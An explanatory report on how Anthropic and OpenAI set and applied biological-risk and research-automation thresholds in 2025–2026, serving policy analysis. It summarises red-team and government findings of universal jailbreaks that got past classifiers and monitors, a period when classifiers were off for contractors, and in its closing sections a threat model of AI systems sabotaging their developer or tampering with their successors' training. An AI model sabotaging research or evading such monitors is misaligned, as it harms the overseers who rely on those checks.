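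Training alone failed on about one in eight of the hardest prompts, so OpenAI added two automated monitors that checked all users' messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and its final answers. A fast classifier flagged conversations about biology, and caught 96% of the biological material in a test set. It passed what it flagged to a slower reasoning model, which decided which of the three groups an answer belonged to and whether the user could see it.

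The reasoning monitor was the weaker of the two. On a difficult test set that included jailbreaks that had beaten an earlier version, it caught 83.8% of the material it should have flagged, and about a third of what it flagged was not dangerous. It would presumably do better on ordinary traffic, which is not what a determined attacker would send. The catch rate is well short of near perfect, so OpenAI's case depended on the layers working together and on catching persistent users before they succeeded.

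OpenAI's account enforcement used automated systems and human reviewers, including experts in biological threats, to look for people trying to make a weapon. OpenAI could ban them, watch for their return under new accounts and, in extreme cases, notify the police. It tested the process on two days of red-team traffic. The system flagged every active red-teamer for high-risk review, and staff banned them all. Those testers were probably easier to spot than a patient attacker who spreads questions over several accounts.

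OpenAI also offered to pay selected researchers to look for universal jailbreaks, and set up a team to fix any that were found after launch. It was building a programme to give vetted biologists a less restricted version, which would still refuse to help with weapons.

### What outside testers found before the agent's launch

Sixteen experienced red-teamers with biosafety-related PhDs tried to get past the agent's protections and made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem behind each of the 16 or decided that the content was allowed, but it did not publish how many it handled each way.

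FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, spent 40 hours over two weeks testing the agent. It found three ways to get past some layers of the safeguards, but not all. It warned that the design relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and use of tools, which could become a single point of failure. It still judged the agent more resistant than other models it had tested in a comparable way.

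The most serious findings came from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). OpenAI gave the institute information a real attacker would lack, including its policy text and the monitors' reasoning. Over four rounds, UK AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but at launch it still planned to send the updated system back for more testing. The evidence OpenAI published at launch therefore didn't include an outside check of the final version.

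OpenAI gave a fuller account in September, in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). UK AISI started testing in May, and the two teams met about once a week until GPT-5 came out in August. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the flaws were configuration errors that let harmful material through without triggering any check. In response to the reports, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies and retrained parts of its classifiers. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger, and that by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings.

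After OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws, unrelated to biology, that testing before launch had missed. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used them to take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

### What changed with GPT-5

When OpenAI released GPT-5 three weeks later, it reused most of ChatGPT agent's protections. It kept the same two monitors and did not test them again for the new model.

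OpenAI did change how it trained GPT-5. Earlier models either answered in full or refused, which works badly when a user disguises the purpose of a question. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give the most helpful answer its policy allowed, which in biology might be a high-level explanation without usable detail. GPT-5 responded safely to 92.1% of the red-teamers' difficult prompts, better than ChatGPT agent. On the sample resembling risky traffic, it scored 95.7%, slightly worse than the agent.

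GPT-5 was also the first model that OpenAI treated as High and offered through its API, which lets developers build a model into their own products. This created a new problem because OpenAI can see the developer's account but may not know who is typing the questions, or whether the developer knows what that person is asking.

OpenAI introduced a field in which developers can label each of their users. If it saw repeated requests for harmful biological information, it would recommend the field to the developer, and it might cut off access if the developer refused. With the labels, it could hold back answers to a suspicious user until the monitors had checked them, or ban only that user. It also screened traffic from customers whose data it had agreed not to store. OpenAI said only that it "may" take many of these steps, so outsiders can't tell how often it does.

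Outside testers put GPT-5 under more pressure than the agent:

- Nineteen red-teamers with PhDs in biology attacked it through the API for about 380 hours and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI thought three contained information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three.
- Participants on a platform run by the security company Gray Swan made 28,367 attempts, and 277 of them produced good jailbreak reports. OpenAI reviewed 60 examples. It found that the monitor would have blocked 58, and that the other two were not real successes.
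- FAR.AI spent 80 hours on it in one week. It found one possible way past the monitors, but the answers were much worse. It did not find an attack that defeated every layer and still produced good answers.
- UK AISI found several ways past the model's own refusals, and one of these attacks got past every layer.

OpenAI was still patching that last attack when it released GPT-5. It argued that anyone developing the attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost their account. It also planned to fix, after launch, some of the weaknesses FAR.AI had found. OpenAI therefore did not delay the release to close a known way around all its safeguards, though the patch may have followed within days. The Preparedness Framework's loose standard for safeguards allowed this, and OpenAI counted the threat of a ban as a safeguard.

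In September, OpenAI described more than 5,000 hours of stress-testing for its biological safeguards. But the GPT-5 system card gives the same figure for all of the model's red-teaming, which also covered violent attacks and attempts to hijack the model through web pages. If these are the same hours, only some of them were spent on biology.

METR also tested GPT-5 over three weeks for risks such as greatly speeding up AI research, and thought them unlikely. But it pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because these risks can also arise before release, through internal use or theft of the model weights.

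### Praise and criticism

The warmest response was Teran's *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards*, written for the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit. She praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence, publishing a detailed system card and inviting extensive outside testing. She relied on OpenAI's description, so she endorsed the approach without checking whether it worked. She left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks, how OpenAI would vet researchers for special access and how quickly it would catch a malicious user.

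Transformer argued in *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* that if models like ChatGPT agent pose a serious risk without safeguards, the public is relying on "the good graces of AI companies" to apply them.

After GPT-5 came out, Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a post on his blog AI Lab Watch, that the companies had changed their argument. Until May 2025, they had claimed that their models were safe because the models lacked dangerous abilities. Now they accepted that the models might have those abilities and claimed that the safeguards made them safe, an argument that fails if the safeguards do.

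Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had published a reasonable plan against misuse through its own services, with decent evidence that it worked, though not a complete case. His main objection was about security. The agent's system card had one paragraph on it, listing general methods such as access control and limits on outgoing data, and OpenAI used almost the same paragraph for GPT-5. It did not name the attackers it could stop or explicitly say that it met its own High standard for security. Stein-Perlman guessed that its protection was slightly above the second of five levels on the research organisation RAND's scale. He thought the third was appropriate because criminals might steal a model and publish it.

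His estimate was a guess, but OpenAI had published nothing that would let anyone make a better one. Outsiders therefore have almost no evidence about the one High-level requirement that could have affected OpenAI's work before launch.

Stein-Perlman also argued that the companies had never shown that their previous generation of models, including OpenAI's o3-pro, lacked dangerous biological abilities. If he is right, the July safeguards were late, and "precautionary" describes them too favorably. OpenAI's statement that its earlier models were already on the cusp of such abilities gives his argument some support.

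OpenAI does not appear to have replied to him directly. Its staff had defended the agent decision a month earlier (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid*). Boaz Barak, a researcher at the company, wrote that releasing the agent without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible". He argued that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so protection depends more on the scarcity of knowledge and skill, which an agent without safeguards could reduce. His colleague Keren Gu listed the protections against misuse. Neither is reported as discussing theft, but Barak's argument makes the security question more pressing, because a thief would have the unprotected model that worried him.

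### The three decisions compared

The law firm Burges Salmon reports that two government bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, also attacked several versions of the safeguard classifiers on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and that Anthropic changed the system's design in response. Both companies took part in this kind of testing voluntarily, according to the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

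Like Anthropic, OpenAI has not published the date it decided to apply the stronger protections. It did not report pausing training, internal use or release for either model.

| | Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT agent | GPT-5 thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Could not rule out the threshold; uplift of 2.53 times against a line of 2.8 | Small gains over models already on the cusp | Readiness for stronger updates; little gain over o3 |
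| Timing | 22 May 2025; preparation began after the February launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17 July 2025, a month after a public warning | 7 August 2025, three weeks after the agent |
| Measures against misuse | Classifiers on questions and answers, later review, bug bounty | Refusal training, two monitors, account bans, bug bounty | The same monitors, new training, controls for API users |
| Protection of weights | More than 100 controls; some insiders excluded | General methods, in one paragraph | Almost the same paragraph |
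| Outside checks | Deloitte, UK and US government bodies, paid jailbreakers | SecureBio, FAR.AI, UK AISI, CAISI | The same four, plus Gray Swan and METR |
| Time between the call and the release | Announced together; internal date unpublished | Announced together; internal date unpublished | Announced together; internal date unpublished |

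## Did the biological safeguards and risk judgements hold up after release?

Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2025 decisions without knowing whether their models would help an amateur do laboratory work. They had graded written plans, quizzes and answers to knowledge questions. Nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a large laboratory experiment in which 153 novices spent the summer of 2025 trying to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce a virus.

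### Did the models help novices in the laboratory?

The participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Their five tasks together modelled building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers gave them goals without instructions and had them choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

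The trial randomly assigned 77 people to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured how much help they could give and did not test the safeguards.

The main outcome was finishing the three central tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) finished all three.

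The AI group did better on most of the smaller measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the fact, because so few people had finished.

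The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The novices also had trouble getting good help from the models. The models often proposed the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube more useful than any single model.

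The trial found no sign of a large effect, as a critic of the precaution could fairly point out. But Anthropic acted because it could not rule the threshold out, and this trial would not have ruled it out either, since its range runs from a slightly lower success rate to more than double. The top of that range is just under Anthropic's 2.8-times line for acceptable uplift, but the two figures aren't comparable, because Anthropic's is a ratio of scores on written plans and the trial's is a ratio of success rates in laboratory work.

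The trial also left out parts of the danger. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they stopped after eight weeks, while a determined attacker could keep going and get better at prompting. Hong and colleagues warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. Sentinel Bio and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic and OpenAI helped to found, funded the trial. Each funder had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

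The trial is even weaker evidence about OpenAI's decisions. The OpenAI models available at the start were o3, o4-mini and older ones, none of which OpenAI had treated as High. GPT-5 became available on 7 August, with about two weeks left.

Anthropic now considers that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 could not meaningfully help a skilled person carry out dangerous biological research, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*. But the ASL-3 decision concerned amateurs, who have more to learn from a model. Anthropic was no surer about amateurs in its first Risk Report, in February 2026, than it had been at launch, and still had "significant uncertainty" about the risk from Opus 4.

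### Jailbreaks, and a gap that needed none

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it expected an effective universal jailbreak to be publicly available on no more than 10 to 20% of days. In its February report, it wrote that it knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since May 2025, so on this measure the classifiers had done better than forecast.

Paid hackers and outside red-teamers found jailbreaks in private, but Anthropic did not publish how many. Anthropic had fixed all but the most recent, though more slowly than it had hoped. In limited testing, most of the jailbreaks seemed to make the model's answers worse. The bug bounty averaged more than 100 active participants a month, and the top payment had risen to $45,000. Because participants sign non-disclosure agreements, outsiders depend on Anthropic's summary of their findings.

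Anthropic had also lost some of its ability to notice jailbreaks in use. Slower classifiers were supposed to catch them by reviewing conversations afterwards, but Anthropic had "de-emphasized" these classifiers because their results were not useful enough to act on. It still paid firms to search public forums and black markets, but conceded that the firms might find nothing in private spaces only because they had failed to get in.

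In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that from May 2025 until April 2026 its blocking classifiers did not run on traffic from the contractors who rate and converse with its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the classifiers and the logging, so nobody could review the flagged conversations without going back to the raw transcripts.

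Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of them had no screening that could have stopped even an amateur attacker. Anthropic thought someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired, most easily as a red-teamer, and that person would not have needed a jailbreak.

In a February footnote, Anthropic wrote that if the classifiers went down and harmful questions got answers, it would count this as similar to a period with a universal jailbreak available, "although worse", and that it expected such events to be rare. By then, the classifiers had been off for the contractors for about nine months. Anthropic's forecast covered only publicly known jailbreaks, so it stayed accurate but missed the largest hole in the system. RSP version 2.2 accepted access controls and monitoring in place of classifiers for internal users, but even if the contractors counted as internal users,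 the vetting was weak and the logs were missing.

Anthropic does not think anyone exploited the gap. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message people had sent, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful that could have served either good or harmful purposes, but no clear misuse. Most of the conversations were short, which would make them less useful if an amateur needs weeks of help.

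The review is reassuring about harm, provided that Sonnet 5 would have recognised an attacker who disguised the purpose of each question. It gives much less support to the original risk judgement. The Next Web reports that Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low, up from the "very low" it had published, and considers other undiscovered problems of the same kind more likely than before. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of the company's risk reports but has not asked for one.

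A smaller failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026. A few contractors had used a flaw to obtain an access key and run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they ran Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the blocking classifiers. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody took model weights.

These are findings about Anthropic's classifiers and contractors. OpenAI built its monitors separately, and none of the results carries over to them.

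### Misuse and false alarms

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) includes cases of people who tried to use Claude for dangerous biology. Anthropic stopped this activity between December 2025 and August 2026. Five of the cases could have supported the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic chose the cases as notable examples, so five is not a count of all attempts.

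All five cases involved working scientists. One had used Claude on a grant application for experiments to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity, and Anthropic saw signs that the work was for a military research body. Anthropic banned the accounts but did not claim that the scientists intended harm, because the same research can help with vaccines. It also found that the people involved had tried to hide the purpose of their work.

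At ASL-3, Anthropic had prepared for an amateur copying a known weapon. These scientists were already trained and wanted help with research. The 2025 classifiers covered a narrow range of material and would have allowed much of this help by design, so the cases are better evidence that the safeguards' original purpose had become too limited than that the safeguards failed at it.

Anthropic widened the safeguards for its most capable models in 2026, which caused many false alarms. Claude Fable 5, the public version of its top model, blocked so much ordinary biology at launch that Anthropic retrained the classifier within months. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that the change cut the number of blocks by about 85%, though the model still refuses virology and toxicology work that could serve either medicine or weapons. Anthropic reports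 in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it consulted experts and rewrote its list of allowed uses before the retraining. The loosening is a reasonable response to over-blocking, and it shows that a company can change a safeguard substantially after release without changing the threshold decision behind it.

### A provisional label that stayed

Anthropic had said that it might return Opus 4 to ASL-2, but it does not appear to have done so. In February 2026, it wrote that since the launch of Opus 4 it had required ASL-3 for every model with similar or greater general capabilities. That rule would make little sense if Anthropic had downgraded Opus 4 itself.

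Anthropic had also shifted the burden of proof. New top models now got ASL-3 without an uplift trial, and Anthropic kept that expensive trial for deciding whether models below the frontier could stay at ASL-2. For Claude Opus 4.6, it reused the Opus 4 result of 2.53 times. The tests it did run gave no reason to reconsider ASL-3. Opus 4.6 scored 91% on the second of the two long virology tasks, up from 72% for Opus 4 and above the 80% line for ruling the threshold in.

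Smaller models could still be released without the ASL-3 label. Anthropic kept Claude Haiku 4.5 at ASL-2 after it scored 76% on the first virology task, below the line for ruling the threshold in but well above the 50% that would have ruled it out. Anthropic had also kept Sonnet 4 at ASL-2 in 2025 despite similar uncertainty.

During 2026, Anthropic replaced the old thresholds with two new ones, CB-1 and CB-2. According to the system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model has CB-1 capabilities if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons, which Anthropic had set aside because getting the materials is a bigger obstacle than knowing how to make the weapons. A model reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop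 a novel weapon.

| Model | Date | Anthropic's judgement | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | May 2025 | Could not rule out CBRN-3 | ASL-3 |
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 | By February 2026 | "Potentially" over the threshold for known weapons | ASL-3 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2, but less clearly than before | Wider biological blocks on Fable; Mythos for vetted users |
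| Opus 5 | July 2026 | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2 | ASL-3 |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | Has CB-1; not CB-2, with some uncertainty | As for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | Treated as CB-1; not CB-2 | Same as Fable 5 and 5.1 |
| Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | Not CB-2 | Strong biological safeguards on Fable; Mythos for vetted users |

Anthropic kept the precautionary label and never resolved the doubt behind it. In February, nine months after the provisional decision, it wrote that its ASL-3 models "potentially" met the threshold and that it was highly uncertain. It was firmer only once, in the card for Mythos 5.1, where it judged that the model "has" CB-1 capabilities. Three weeks later, it went back to saying that it would "treat" Opus 5.5 as having them. Anthropic had found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level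 knowledge could use even Mythos 5 to make chemical or biological weapons, according to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary on the education site DeepLearning.AI.

By then the distinction made little practical difference, because Anthropic applied the protections either way. The practice also spread to the less capable Sonnet line. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who could not otherwise make a weapon. According to its transparency page, Anthropic treated the next model, Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

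OpenAI's precaution lasted too, at least as far as GPT-5.5.

### The harder threshold

CB-2 is a better test of Anthropic's caution, because declaring that a model had reached it would be a new step. In February, Opus 4.6 averaged 0.603 on questions about unusual biological engineering, compared with 0.45 for Opus 4 and 0.14 for people with PhDs. Anthropic treated the test as a weak signal and judged that the model fell short of the level that would matter for novel weapons.

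In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

That second statement would have been awkward under the earlier wording of the threshold. According to The Next Web, Anthropic changed the threshold from AI that could "significantly help" such people to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an automated record of changes to company documents, traces the new wording to version 3.3 of the RSP and notes that Anthropic called it a clarification. The record is based on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, so Anthropic changed the threshold shortly before releasing the model that came closest to it. In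 2025, it had also loosened its security footnote eight days before launching Opus 4.

Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since the old phrase was vague and almost any capable model helps a team of experts somewhat. But Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the new version covers only substitution for scarce experts and leaves out other ways a model could help someone develop a novel weapon. A model that made a competent team much faster without replacing anyone on it might never reach CB-2.

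Anthropic strengthened its safeguards when it released Mythos 5, even though it had not declared the threshold crossed. It restricted the full model to vetted organisations and put wider biological blocks on the public version. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a LessWrong post, compares this with the Opus 4 decision, because both times Anthropic added protections without concluding that a threshold had been crossed. The post proposes published intermediate levels, each with its own trigger, so that outsiders could follow decisions made when the evidence is unclear.

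Outsiders now have trouble following the risk judgements. *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examined the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that the judgement rested mostly on people probing the model and finding that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas. Such probing is slow, and its results depend on who does it. The newest automated test for CB-2 that the reviewers knew of dated from May. Anthropic relied on similar grounds for Opus 5.5, which differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

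Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, and the risk judgement again rested on the model's weaknesses. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes the results of an exercise in which teams used the model on demanding research problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in the other thought they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without it. But no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still overestimated how new its ideas were.

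Mowshowitz agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, but he complained that Anthropic had not made clear what higher number would have triggered the threshold. He also doubted that gradual comparisons of this kind would catch the model that finally crosses the threshold. For Opus 4, Anthropic had at least published its 2.8-times line.

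## How do research-automation thresholds differ from biological ones?

Anthropic has published the kind of threshold for research automation that Mowshowitz found missing for novel biological weapons. A research-automation threshold is the point at which AI does, or greatly speeds up, AI development. Anthropic now sets its threshold at a doubling of the speed of AI progress. In 2025, OpenAI set the higher of its two levels at roughly a fivefold speed-up. Both companies worry that people could not supervise progress that fast. Anthropic also worries that models doing the research could tamper with the training of their successors.

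### Anthropic's two levels in 2025

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), a model reached the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at the company. It reached the higher level, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically accelerate effective scaling.

Anthropic measured scaling by effective compute, which counts better methods as well as more computation. If a new method gives a model the performance that used to take three times the computation, effective compute has tripled. Anthropic estimated that from 2018 to 2024 the computation behind leading models grew by a factor of 4.2 a year. Better algorithms added a factor of 2.8, and improvements made after the main training run added a factor of 3, an informal guess. Together these give growth of about 35 times a year, or 1,225 times over two years, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000.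 The threshold was 1,000-fold growth in a single year, observed or projected, in the effective compute of the world's most capable model.

At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required the ASL-3 Security Standard, the same protection against theft it applied to Claude Opus 4, and a written "affirmative case". The case had to identify the main risks from models pursuing goals their developers did not intend and explain how the company had reduced those risks to an acceptable level. At AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least ASL-4 security, which would have to stop theft by states, and expected to need more. It had not yet defined ASL-4, but promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold before training or releasing a model that reached it. Neither level required the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, under which Anthropic had built its biological classifiers.

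Anthropic had put ASL-3 security in place in May 2025, so by 2026 the affirmative case was the only new requirement for a model that reached the AI R&D-4 threshold. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold, but wrote that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it liked. Under version 2.2 of its policy, failing to rule out the threshold would have counted as reaching it. Anthropic still published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work, as it had promised a few months earlier. In effect, it supplied the main protection without conceding that the model had reached the threshold, much as it had with Opus 4. Anthropic replaced the policy two weeks later.

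### What Anthropic changed in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective 24 February, removed both levels. The nearest successor to AI R&D-4 is a threshold for AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The successor to AI R&D-5 is a threshold for "automated R&D". In principle it also covers fields such as energy and weapons, but Anthropic tests only for AI research.

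Anthropic also changed what happens when a model crosses a threshold. In version 2.2, it promised not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and mentioned in a footnote that it might relax safeguards because of a competitor. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stronger protections are in the second group, and Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

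Anthropic gave two main reasons. The first was that it had been able to meet ASL-3 alone, but thought the higher levels might be impossible to meet without governments and other companies. For example, it cited a RAND report that describes security against top-priority operations by the most capable states as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy, but thought this would defeat their purpose. The second reason was that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

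The first reason is a good one for not promising security that can withstand state attackers. It is a weaker reason for dropping the promise to pause, because a company can always stop training a model, even if it cannot protect it. The case for dropping that promise therefore depends on the argument about competition, and Anthropic acknowledged in the policy that the situation this argument relies on had not yet arisen.

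Some promises to delay survive in an appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the version of 8 July. They apply to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those over the automated R&D threshold:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to follow, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
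- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, it will delay until it matches or exceeds their overall protection.

Neither promise applies if a rival is close behind and its safeguards are weak or unknown, which is roughly the race Anthropic said it was preparing for. Anthropic wrote that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and a revision in April made explicit that it remains free to do so. Pausing training, internal use or release at this threshold would therefore usually be voluntary, whereas version 2.2 could have required a pause in training.

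Anthropic's remaining unconditional promises are mostly to work towards goals. At this threshold, it commits to pursue the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy. Anthropic describes these as public goals that it will grade itself on, not as hard commitments.

The rewrite did strengthen disclosure. Under version 2.2, the public learned about a model's dangers mainly when Anthropic released it. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses research-automation or sabotage risks well beyond those it has already analysed. If a model crosses the automated R&D threshold and the public version of Anthropic's risk report omits important information, an outside reviewer must see the fuller version and publish a commentary.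 If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that competitors pose the same risk, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, neither of which had a vote on launches in 2025.

### Four definitions of dramatic acceleration

Anthropic has worded the higher threshold in four ways since May 2025, three of them within five months of 2026.

| RSP version | What counts as crossing |
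|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | Effective compute of the world's most capable model grows about 1,000 times in a year |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost; or progress is double the rate expected without significant help from AI, plausibly because of automation |
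| 3.4, July 2026 | The same replacement test; or progress is double both the rate expected without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate seen without it, and further acceleration seems likely |

"Competitive cost" means within a factor of five. "Sustained" means over at least three generations of models.

The doubling applies to progress in overall AI ability, not to the productivity of researchers. In Anthropic's example, computation normally triples in a year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of that growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). If AI instead helped researchers improve algorithms at twice the usual rate while the supply of chips grew as before, algorithms would become 9 times as efficient and computation would triple, a 27-fold increase. That is a year and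 a half of ordinary progress, well short of the threshold.

The July change made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic had considered a scenario in which AI progress held steady only because AI tools were making up for a slowdown in everything else. It decided that this would not count, because the trend might continue and the threshold is meant to identify the start of a runaway acceleration.

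This makes sense if the worry is speed. But a company in that position would already depend on AI for much of its research, and the opportunities for sabotage would be the same whether progress was steady or doubling. Anthropic has a separate threshold for sabotage, under which it plans to describe its models' abilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

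OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers research automation under the name AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level if its effect is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches the Critical level if it can improve itself recursively, which OpenAI equates with fully automated AI research and development.

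OpenAI named two signs of the Critical level, either of which is enough. The early sign is an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists. The late sign is a generation of improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months.

At its High threshold, OpenAI requires its High standard of security. At Critical, it promised to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, which it had not done in 2025. This promise is firmer than Anthropic's current one, although OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

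OpenAI's promise also applies to a more distant event. Anthropic's threshold is double the normal speed of progress, while OpenAI's lagging indicator is five times the 2024 speed. The companies measure progress differently, so the two numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a company could be well past the first and far short of the second. Under OpenAI's 2025 wording, its research could accelerate threefold and it would still need only the High protections, unless it also had the superhuman agent.

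These definitions may not last. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from December 2023, because it no longer fits the systems the company is building (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). The company was responding to problems in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that the company's Astra model might be Critical in cybersecurity. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI still used the existing framework to designate Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

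OpenAI also made a broader statement outside the framework, in a September blog post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It wrote that fully autonomous self-improvement was not happening and that "we should not pursue it unless and until it can be done safely". This would rule out deliberately reaching the Critical level without safeguards. But OpenAI attached no test to the statement, which doesn't cover the partial automation that comes first.

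### The danger is inside the company

Anthropic changed a security footnote before launching Opus 4 and defended the change by arguing that the danger at AI R&D-4 comes mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within.

Classifiers on customer traffic can do little about this. A biological classifier screens conversations with users for a narrow range of harmful material. An AI agent that edits training code at an employee's request produces ordinary engineering work, which has no forbidden subject to screen for. That work also doesn't pass through the public product.

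Withholding a model from release also reduces risk much less at research-automation thresholds than at biological ones. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, keeping it inside the company removes most of the danger, provided nobody steals it. But an unreleased model can still speed up the company's own AI research, including by helping to train its successor, and fewer outsiders will have examined it. METR made a related point about GPT-5 when it warned that some risks arise before release.

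Both companies' 2025 biological rules were looser for internal use than for public release, which made sense because employees were unlikely to attempt a biological attack. At a research-automation threshold, the activities to restrict are internal use and training.

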